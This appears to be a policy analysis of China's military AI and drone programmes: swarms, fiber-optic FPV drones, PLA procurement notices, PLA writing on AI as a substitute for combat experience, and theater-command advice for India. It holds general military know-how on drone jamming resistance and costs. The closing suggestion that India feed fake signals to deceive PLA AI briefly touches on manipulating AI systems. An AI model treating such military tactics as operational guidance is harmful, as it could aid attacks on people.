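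Some of the newer activity is closer to informatization than to intelligentization. *PLA Air Force unveils three-drone system with GJ-3A debut* (Liang, 2026) reports that in August 2026 state television showed the WZ-7, WZ-10 and new GJ-3A supplying intelligence to the army, navy and rocket force, with the GJ-3A taking over surveillance when the other two returned. Sharing intelligence like this doesn't require the drones to make decisions. A photograph in China Military Online's *UAV engages in reconnaissance training* (2026) shows drone troops of the Xinjiang Military Command on their way to joint ground and air reconnaissance training in October.

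### Swarms after 2023

Swarms have made more progress towards autonomy. In March 2026 state television showed Atlas, whose launcher carries 48 drones and whose command system coordinates 96, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). Hosford reports in *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) that CETC claims one person can control a 96-drone swarm. Atlas seems to have grown out of a launcher that CETC tested in 2020, which also carried 48 drones.

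Ninety-six is fewer than the 200 drones CETC flew that year, but the size of a swarm matters less than how many people it needs and whether it survives jamming. CETC's engineers say their drones can finish the mission together "even with zero signal". Viewers can't tell from a video whether this means the drones have lost their operator but can still talk to one another over short distances, or that each is carrying on with its last order, which would make them a salvo again. In either case nobody could call off the attack, because "human-on-the-loop" control depends on the same radio link that autonomy is supposed to make unnecessary.

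Claims about the Jiutian, a large drone that releases smaller ones, are less well supported. ISW cites Chinese sources for a swarm of 100 drones. Cheung and McReynolds (2025), in *Autonomous Battlefield*, repeat a report from Baijiahao, a Chinese blogging platform, that the Jiutian launched 200 micro-drones in Syria and that they held 95 percent of their formation under heavy jamming. That report deserves little weight without better evidence.

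The three-drone attack in the table has also only partly advanced. In the US Army intelligence article *China’s UAS Revolution Advances From Prototype to Practical Application*, Wood and Kite (2025) describe the FH-95 as supporting ground forces but still list the FH-97 as a prototype.

### A drone on a cable

To illustrate the claim that algorithms now decide wars, Saxena's August 2026 account of the Xinhua explainer uses a much simpler weapon, the fiber-optic first-person-view (FPV) drone. The pilot of an FPV drone watches its camera feed through goggles or on a screen and steers it into the target. Most FPV drones send video and receive commands by radio, so a jammer can block both.

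A fiber-optic drone unspools glass fiber behind it as it flies. Video and commands travel through the fiber as light, which radio jammers can't affect. The drone also needs no radio transmitter that could give away its position. Narang quotes a Chinese industry report claiming that fiber raises the hit rate from 30 percent to over 50 percent.

Saxena puts the cost of a drone at a few thousand dollars, against armor worth millions. If a drone costs $3,000 and half of them hit, the attacker spends about $30,000 on drones to destroy a tank, even if it takes five hits. This leaves out the cost of the pilots and of finding the tank, but the omitted costs would have to be enormous for the attack to cost more than the tank.

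The cable adds weight. Narang lists a Chinese guidance kit that weighs 1.1 kg for 5 km of range and 2.2 kg for 10 km. At that rate, 40 km would weigh almost 9 kg, which a small quadcopter would struggle to lift along with a warhead. Chinese makers advertise 40 km, so they must be using lighter fiber or bigger drones. A Chinese article in Narang's study says the cable falls slack behind the drone and won't tangle or break in hard maneuvers, which sounds optimistic for a forest or a city. Each drone also needs its own pilot, so the method suits swarms poorly.

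Almost none of this concerns AI. The same Chinese article describes the fiber-optic drones in Ukraine as remotely controlled by wire, with a camera, a control system and a human doing all the guidance. It adds that nobody had yet found one with intelligent image guidance for the final approach. Narang infers from this that the PLA is developing such a version, but that doesn't follow.

AI would be an alternative to the cable. Hosford found a small Chinese company, Xuzhou Shuotai, advertising an "autonomous target recognition" module for FPV quadcopters. If the module works, a drone that loses its radio link near the target could still finish the attack, without having to carry a spool of cable. The cable is a good example of cheap precision and supports the explainer's slogan that detection equals destruction, but it is almost no evidence that algorithms determine victory.

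### What the PLA took from Ukraine

This mismatch is a small example of a pattern ISW sees across the PLA. Its analysts argue that Chinese officers had invested in AI swarms and large drones before 2022 and now interpret the war in Ukraine in light of those investments. Cheap, expendable FPV drones dominate the fighting there, while swarms have hardly appeared. Yet a PLA Daily article of 25 March 2026 used the war to argue that AI-driven swarms would be the next stage. Another PLA Daily commentary, on Russia's Rubikon drone centre, praised the centre's results without discussing the low-cost drones used to achieve them.

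Other Chinese writers give more attention to cheap drones. Cheung and McReynolds describe analysts who admire how FPV drones defeat tanks, and 2024 PLA Daily coverage of Russia's use of fiber-optic ones. They also find an ongoing dispute over whether AI should be the core of future drone forces or just a supplement. McCauley's *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* examines a March 2026 PLA Daily article on "winning by quantity". Pei Shuai and Shi Haiming, of China's National Defense University, predicted in January 2026 that cheap and expensive drones would rise together.

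ISW's claim about cost is therefore too strong, as its own analysts partly concede when they write only of "elements within the PLA". Its claim about swarms is better supported. The article McCauley examines calls for large numbers of drones in the form of swarms, and Cheung and McReynolds report that Chinese experts treat Russia's Shahed-136 attack drones as proof that swarms work in combat. But Shaheds usually fly set routes to set targets, so launching them in large numbers shows the value of a salvo without showing that drones can divide tasks among themselves in battle.

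Saxena's column is consistent with both sides of this argument. Xinhua's writers use a cheap FPV drone as an example, so they can hardly be overlooking such drones, but they still draw the lesson about algorithms that the PLA believed before the war. ISW also accepts that the PLA's approach may eventually prove better. Swarms might work against Taiwan's air defences, which pose a different problem from trenches in Ukraine.

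### Becoming the main force

The explainer's demand that unmanned units become the "main force" is easier to check, because it would change how the PLA organizes and trains. The PLA already has dedicated drone units. Saxena's 2023 document describes drone brigades, companies or battalions across the five theater commands, and a drone regiment in the rocket force. She also cites a brigade, displayed at the 2022 Zhuhai airshow, that includes a drone battalion, but the brigade's title contains the words "Military Trade", which suggests a package for foreign buyers.

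ISW proposes a stricter test, which is whether ordinary combined-arms brigades have FPV companies and whether pilots are trained in large numbers. There are early signs of this. Narang reports that brigades of the 71st Group Army received fiber-optic FPV drones in early 2025 and that other units have since practised flying, assembling and repairing FPV drones. But the evidence is mostly training footage. By comparison, Ukraine was making 200,000 FPV drones a month in 2024, according to the industry report Narang quotes.

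Ground robots are at a similar stage. Singleton and colleagues describe four-legged robot "wolves" that carry about 20 kg for nearly two hours and scout ahead of infantry in mock towns. China Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026) shows soldiers training with robot dogs and drones. In both cases, the machines go in front and the soldiers do most of the fighting. This is still the first of the three stages in Saxena's 2024 document, in which people lead and unmanned systems support them.

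Using drones as opponents in training may bring quicker benefits because it doesn't depend on advanced AI. Saxena's 2024 document describes a 2018 exercise in the Tianshan mountains in which simulated enemy aircraft surprised an anti-aircraft unit by changing height and direction unpredictably. The assessors found many of the unit's positions in flames. A few pilots with cheap FPV drones could give troops a similar test every week.

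## Whether Chinese writings and purchases show real capability

Evidence that the PLA wants military AI is much easier to find than evidence that the AI works. In its January 2026 post, the Takshashila Institution argues that expectations exceed what the PLA has demonstrated. It adds that using AI as a substitute for combat experience may hide deeper problems in training, jointness and campaign design. Jointness is the ability of the army, navy, air force and other forces to plan and fight together. Campaign design means arranging battles and supply movements to achieve the aim of the war. For example, a targeting program that helps sink an enemy warship won't help a commander decide whether the navy should be hunting that ship.

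Saxena makes a similar case in her August 2026 column. She names three unresolved problems: slow intelligentization, graft and "official airs" (officers' taste for privilege), and a failure to put quality above quantity. She reports that, besides poor integration, Xinhua admits in its explainer to weak combat effectiveness and algorithms poorly suited to their tasks. Engineers can fix bad algorithms with time and money, but graft is harder to fix because some of the officers who would have to stop it are profiting from it.

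Her 2023 drone document also describes constraints within the industry, most of them taken from the report by Research Capital. Engines, stealth and intelligent control need long and expensive investment, which few private firms can afford. Strict compliance rules are hardest on newcomers. State companies, PLA institutes and state-backed universities therefore dominate, and Saxena fears that without competition they will stop innovating. Her concern is plausible for aircraft but less so for software, since private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts that the Jamestown Foundation studied.

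Some of the external constraints Saxena describes are stronger than others. American limits on investment in Chinese chips and AI could matter a good deal. She also expects the loss of foreign markets to hurt drone makers, and cites Russia's import of at least 37 Chinese drones, worth about $103,000, in the five months to April 2023. That is less than $2,800 per drone. The reported sale of four WJ-700s to Algeria was worth about 1,400 times as much, so losing the Russian trade she describes would hardly affect a maker of military drones.

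### What each kind of evidence proves

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the PLA has software that can pick out a warship in a crowded shipping lane.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Patent | Someone designed a method, and examiners thought it new | Whether anyone built it |
| Article | An author holds a view or reports a test, and an editor was willing to print it | Whether commanders agree, and whether the method works outside the laboratory |
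| Procurement notice | A unit wanted the software enough to ask for bids | Whether a supplier delivered it and whether it worked |
| Exercise report | Troops used the software, in conditions that the organizers chose | How it would do against a real enemy, and what the report left out |
| Fielded unit | The PLA has assigned people and equipment to the job | How well they do it, and whether other services receive their data |

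Some notices record a contract award and list the supplier and perhaps the price, but they still don't prove delivery. A fielded unit is the strongest evidence in the table, though it is weaker evidence for AI than for older weapons. An analyst can estimate a tank's range and firepower from a satellite photograph, but can't tell from one whether a drone has excellent target recognition or none.

### Nine thousand requests

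Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gathered the largest collection of purchasing evidence, more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found the requests using keywords and a language model, used a model to translate them, and then read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese originals. They focused on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and left most robots and vehicles for later studies.

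The requests cover every domain of war. One buyer wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted software to recognize submarines by sound, work out satellite orbits, or make deepfakes from a library of material in at least ten languages. Many of the requests concern the sea and space, where the United States is strong. This somewhat supports the idea of a gap, since a navy that could already find American submarines reliably would have less reason to keep asking for help.

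Most of the contracts were small, and many had deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA was running experiments and probably had low expectations of each one. This doesn't by itself show weakness, because a buyer running many cheap trials can accept that most will fail, and may learn faster than one who spends ten years on a single system. However, many notices required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out some of the newest firms.

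CSET's collection of purchase notices contains no classified projects or major weapons, so it may miss the PLA's best systems. It may also exaggerate the role of AI, because some buyers asked only for an "algorithm" and could have meant ordinary orbital mechanics. The notices are no longer online, and CSET withholds references to individual documents, so other researchers can't easily check whether anyone fulfilled a request. Probasco and colleagues say they cannot tell how far the PLA has adopted any of this. Their evidence is also getting old, since a six-month project advertised at the end of 2024 should have finished in 2025.

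### AI in place of experience

The best evidence for the claim about shortcuts is what PLA authors write. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025), a colonel in Japan's army, examined all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the PLA Daily published in 2023. Of these, 132 discussed intelligentization, including 40 on decision-making, 27 on unmanned weapons, 14 on influencing what people think and 10 on understanding the battlefield.

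Some authors expect AI to take over command in phases. It would first help a commander find similar wars in history, then write whole operational plans, and finally run the battle. Others argue that AI could predict future wars without learning from human experience of war. They point to AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, which mastered Go by playing against itself, without studying human games.

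This states the shortcut very clearly, but the comparison is poor. AlphaZero trained with the exact rules of Go, so every game it played against itself was a real game. Nobody knows the exact rules of a war over Taiwan, so a simulated war reflects its programmers' guesses about how often missiles miss and when frightened troops stop fighting. The best way to check those guesses is with data from real combat.

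*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organization RAND, reviewed more than 100 articles published from January 2024 to July 2025 in 16 academic journals and the official press. PLA researchers complained of too little real-world data for training AI, particularly for underwater operations and complex air combat. They proposed collecting more data in exercises, generating artificial data and designing algorithms that need less data. But artificial data has the same weakness as a simulated war. Because the PLA lacks combat experience, it also lacks combat data to train AI on, so AI is a poor substitute for that experience. The PLA can study other countries' wars, and one request in CSET's collection was for rapid translation of Ukrainian documents, but other armies won't hand over most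 of their data.

Many PLA authors know this. In Takagi's survey, some warned that battlefield data arrives unlabelled and that the enemy will have falsified part of it. Takagi concludes that the PLA understands the limits of AI and is betting on it anyway, because it expects new forms of war in which the old problems no longer matter. One author compares these problems to the horse manure of early twentieth-century London, which seemed insoluble until cars replaced horses, but the comparison is reassuring only if the PLA already has the technology to fight in these new ways.

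Takagi's conclusion also treats the PLA as if it held a single view. The hundreds of articles were written by different people, who may include enthusiasts who ignore the limits and sceptics who reject the bet. Takagi doesn't count how many authors held each view.

A related idea is that AI could make up for weak officers. The PLA has long complained of "five incapables", meaning that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees decision aids as a way to compensate for such weaknesses. That is their interpretation, and the requests they quote don't give this reason. Wang and colleagues are more cautious and list compensating for weak officers as a use to watch for in future. They also quote a PLA Daily author who argues, using a violin as an analogy,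 that the user matters more than the tool.

Wang and colleagues found reports from several regions of PLA units using AI to manage logistics information, and many accounts of AI in education and simulated training. For faster combat decisions and cooperation among unmanned systems, they found only concepts, with no concrete applications or published results. This difference is their most useful finding for the gap argument, but it could partly reflect secrecy, since an army has less reason to hide its logistics software than its targeting software. They also stopped collecting material in July 2025, eight months before state television showed the Atlas swarm. That demonstration goes beyond a concept, though it falls well short of proving that the swarm works in combat.

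The two surveys differ on risk. Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation or of AI escaping human control, and suggest that these may be blind spots. Takagi found PLA Daily authors worrying about both in 2023. Most of the RAND sample comes from technical journals, where an engineer writing about radar has little reason to discuss escalation. The gaps may therefore reflect the choice of journals more than the PLA's thinking.

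### Jointness opposite India

Saxena has studied how China's military services work together most closely in the Western Theater Command. Before the reforms that began in 2015, China had military regions whose commanders struggled to give each service equal weight in joint training. In a war, Beijing would have put temporary commanders in charge. The Western Theater Command has directed the army, air force and missile units in its area since February 2016, but the services' own headquarters still organize, train and equip them. If the theater commander wants army radars to send data to air force missiles, he depends on equipment that two other headquarters chose.

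In her 2024 study of the command, Saxena uses Chinese reports of failed drills as a guide to its weaknesses. Besides the anti-aircraft exercise that ended with positions in flames, she describes a March 2018 inspection of an air force brigade. The soldiers performed well together, but those the inspectors picked at random gave unclear commands and moved awkwardly. The command then began its inspections with headquarters officers, so that poor instructors would not pass on their mistakes.

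Both drills are eight years old, and each tested a unit from a single service. They are good evidence of weak training at the time but offer little evidence of how well the services worked together. Air defence is a better example of cooperation between them. By 2021, battalions from an army air defence brigade had begun to join the chain of command of an air force base. The army's crews were better against low-flying targets, and the air force contributed long-range expertise. Prathibha (2022), in *PLA Western Theatre Command Lays Stress on Joint Operations Capabilities*, also found that the command's exercises were meant to integrate information command between the services.

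The main obstacle is the influence of the ground force, which had dominated the PLA for decades. ThePrint, an Indian news site, lists ending that dominance among the aims of the 2015 reforms. In the 2023 document, Saxena mistakenly gives a Chinese phrase that means "overcoming the influence of the big army" as the term for "multi-domain integrated joint operations".

Saxena concludes that the command is "rapidly evolving". In *How to become combat-ready*, published in the Indian Express the same year, Saxena (2024) wrote that the PLA was "many steps ahead" of India on theater commands. This is compatible with the January post's claim of weak jointness, because the PLA can be ahead of India and still far behind its own plans. She largely left procurement out of the 2024 study, so it can't show whether the services bought systems that can exchange data, without which software has little to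 integrate.

Better organization does not automatically mean superiority either. Saxena cites a 2020 count of 250 Indian fighter jets against 157 in the Western Theater Command, and she calls air power the command's biggest challenge.

### Self-criticism and the Politburo's money

Much of the evidence for a gap comes from the PLA's own admissions, which can serve political purposes. In his November 2026 commentary, Zhang Xicheng warns that weapons which stay in laboratories and on display stands will never become combat power. He names no unit, weapon or exercise, and he follows each fault he describes with an instruction to think differently, connect systems or train harder. He could have written all of this without any new evidence. Academic authors have motives too. For example, a researcher presenting an algorithm for scarce data has a reason to say that data is scarce.

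Even so, the complaints are too persistent to be only a campaign. An earlier CSET study used 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 to list the obstacles that Chinese defence experts saw in military AI. Researchers were still describing obstacles in the journals that Wang and colleagues read, and Zhang was still describing them in late 2026. Engineers and political writers have different reasons to complain, so their agreement is good evidence that the problems exist, though poor evidence of how serious they are.

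Saxena relies most on self-criticism when she reads the Politburo's July 2026 remarks on quality as an admission of wasted money and concludes that the era of throwing money at the problem is over. Xinhua's account of the session does not include the words "burden" and "hindrance", or the remedy she quotes, "high efficiency, low cost, and sustainable development". Xinhua's English report instead says Xi praised "historic achievements" since 2012, and mentions no limit on spending.

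The Politburo discussed quality in connection with corruption. In the Chinese account, the call for tighter supervision of major projects appears in the same sentence as the fight against corruption. Xinhua's commentary adds that supervisors should watch closely where the money goes and how officials use their power. Since people tend to call for this kind of scrutiny after money has been misused, the texts support a weaker version of Saxena's claim, that the Party believes graft or poor work has damaged some major projects.

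They don't show how much money was lost or whether any of it was meant for AI. The timing is also a reason for caution, because Xi had recently purged Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and a purge makes it convenient to blame old failures on the people removed. Published audits or a list of cancelled projects would be better evidence of waste.

### Advice for India

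In the 2024 column, Saxena asked India for a firm timetable for its planned theater commands and a larger modernization fund whose unspent money would carry over each year. Her evidence supports both requests reasonably well. China's Western Theater Command was still correcting basic faults two years after its creation, which is a good reason for India to start early. India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, has noted that theater reforms took some countries more than two decades.

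*Tech By Theater*, a 2025 post from the Takshashila Institution, proposes a bolder plan. Each theater command would get a "tech fusion pod" that combines research with planning for attack and defence. The pods would bring in ethical hackers, commercial drone operators and AI "staff" for simulations. Each theater would defend its own networks and critical infrastructure, and India would break up its national cyber and space agencies.

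The Chinese evidence supports the pods better than it supports breaking up the agencies. Engineers who work beside border troops could help them stop using new equipment in old ways, one of Zhang's main complaints. But the PLA's most persistent problem is connecting its systems, and separate cyber teams in each theater could easily build systems that don't work together. A satellite also passes over every theater, so it is hard to assign to one. China keeps its cyber, aerospace and information forces directly under the Central Military Commission. The Takshashila post reasonably wants India to avoid copying China. It says the headquarters of the joint staff would "coordinate" the pods, but it doesn't explain how they would share data, which is the hardest part, or where each would find enough specialists.

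The post also proposes regional training centres, noting that India has only one institution for signals intelligence training, at Mhow. Regional training makes sense because, according to Saxena's study, altitude and weather affect equipment ranging from artillery to delivery drones. However, PLA researchers who want officers to understand AI better have proposed a unified curriculum. India could teach the same course everywhere and practise it in local conditions.

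In her most recent advice, from August 2026, Saxena wrote that India's window to prepare was "more expansive - and yet, shorter than ever before." She seems to mean that the purges have given India an opportunity, which will close when Xi installs new military leaders by the Party Congress in October 2027, about fourteen months after she wrote.

The purges are good evidence of disruption in Beijing but weaker evidence of a pause on the border, because stealth drones reached Shigatse in 2025, when Xi was already removing senior officers. Indian units could practise with decoys and false radio signals within the fourteen-month window, but it is far too short to create theater commands, so the case for those commands shouldn't depend on it. PLA researchers already worry that fake signals, maps and videos could deceive their AI, and India could exploit that weakness without knowing exactly how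 large the gap is.
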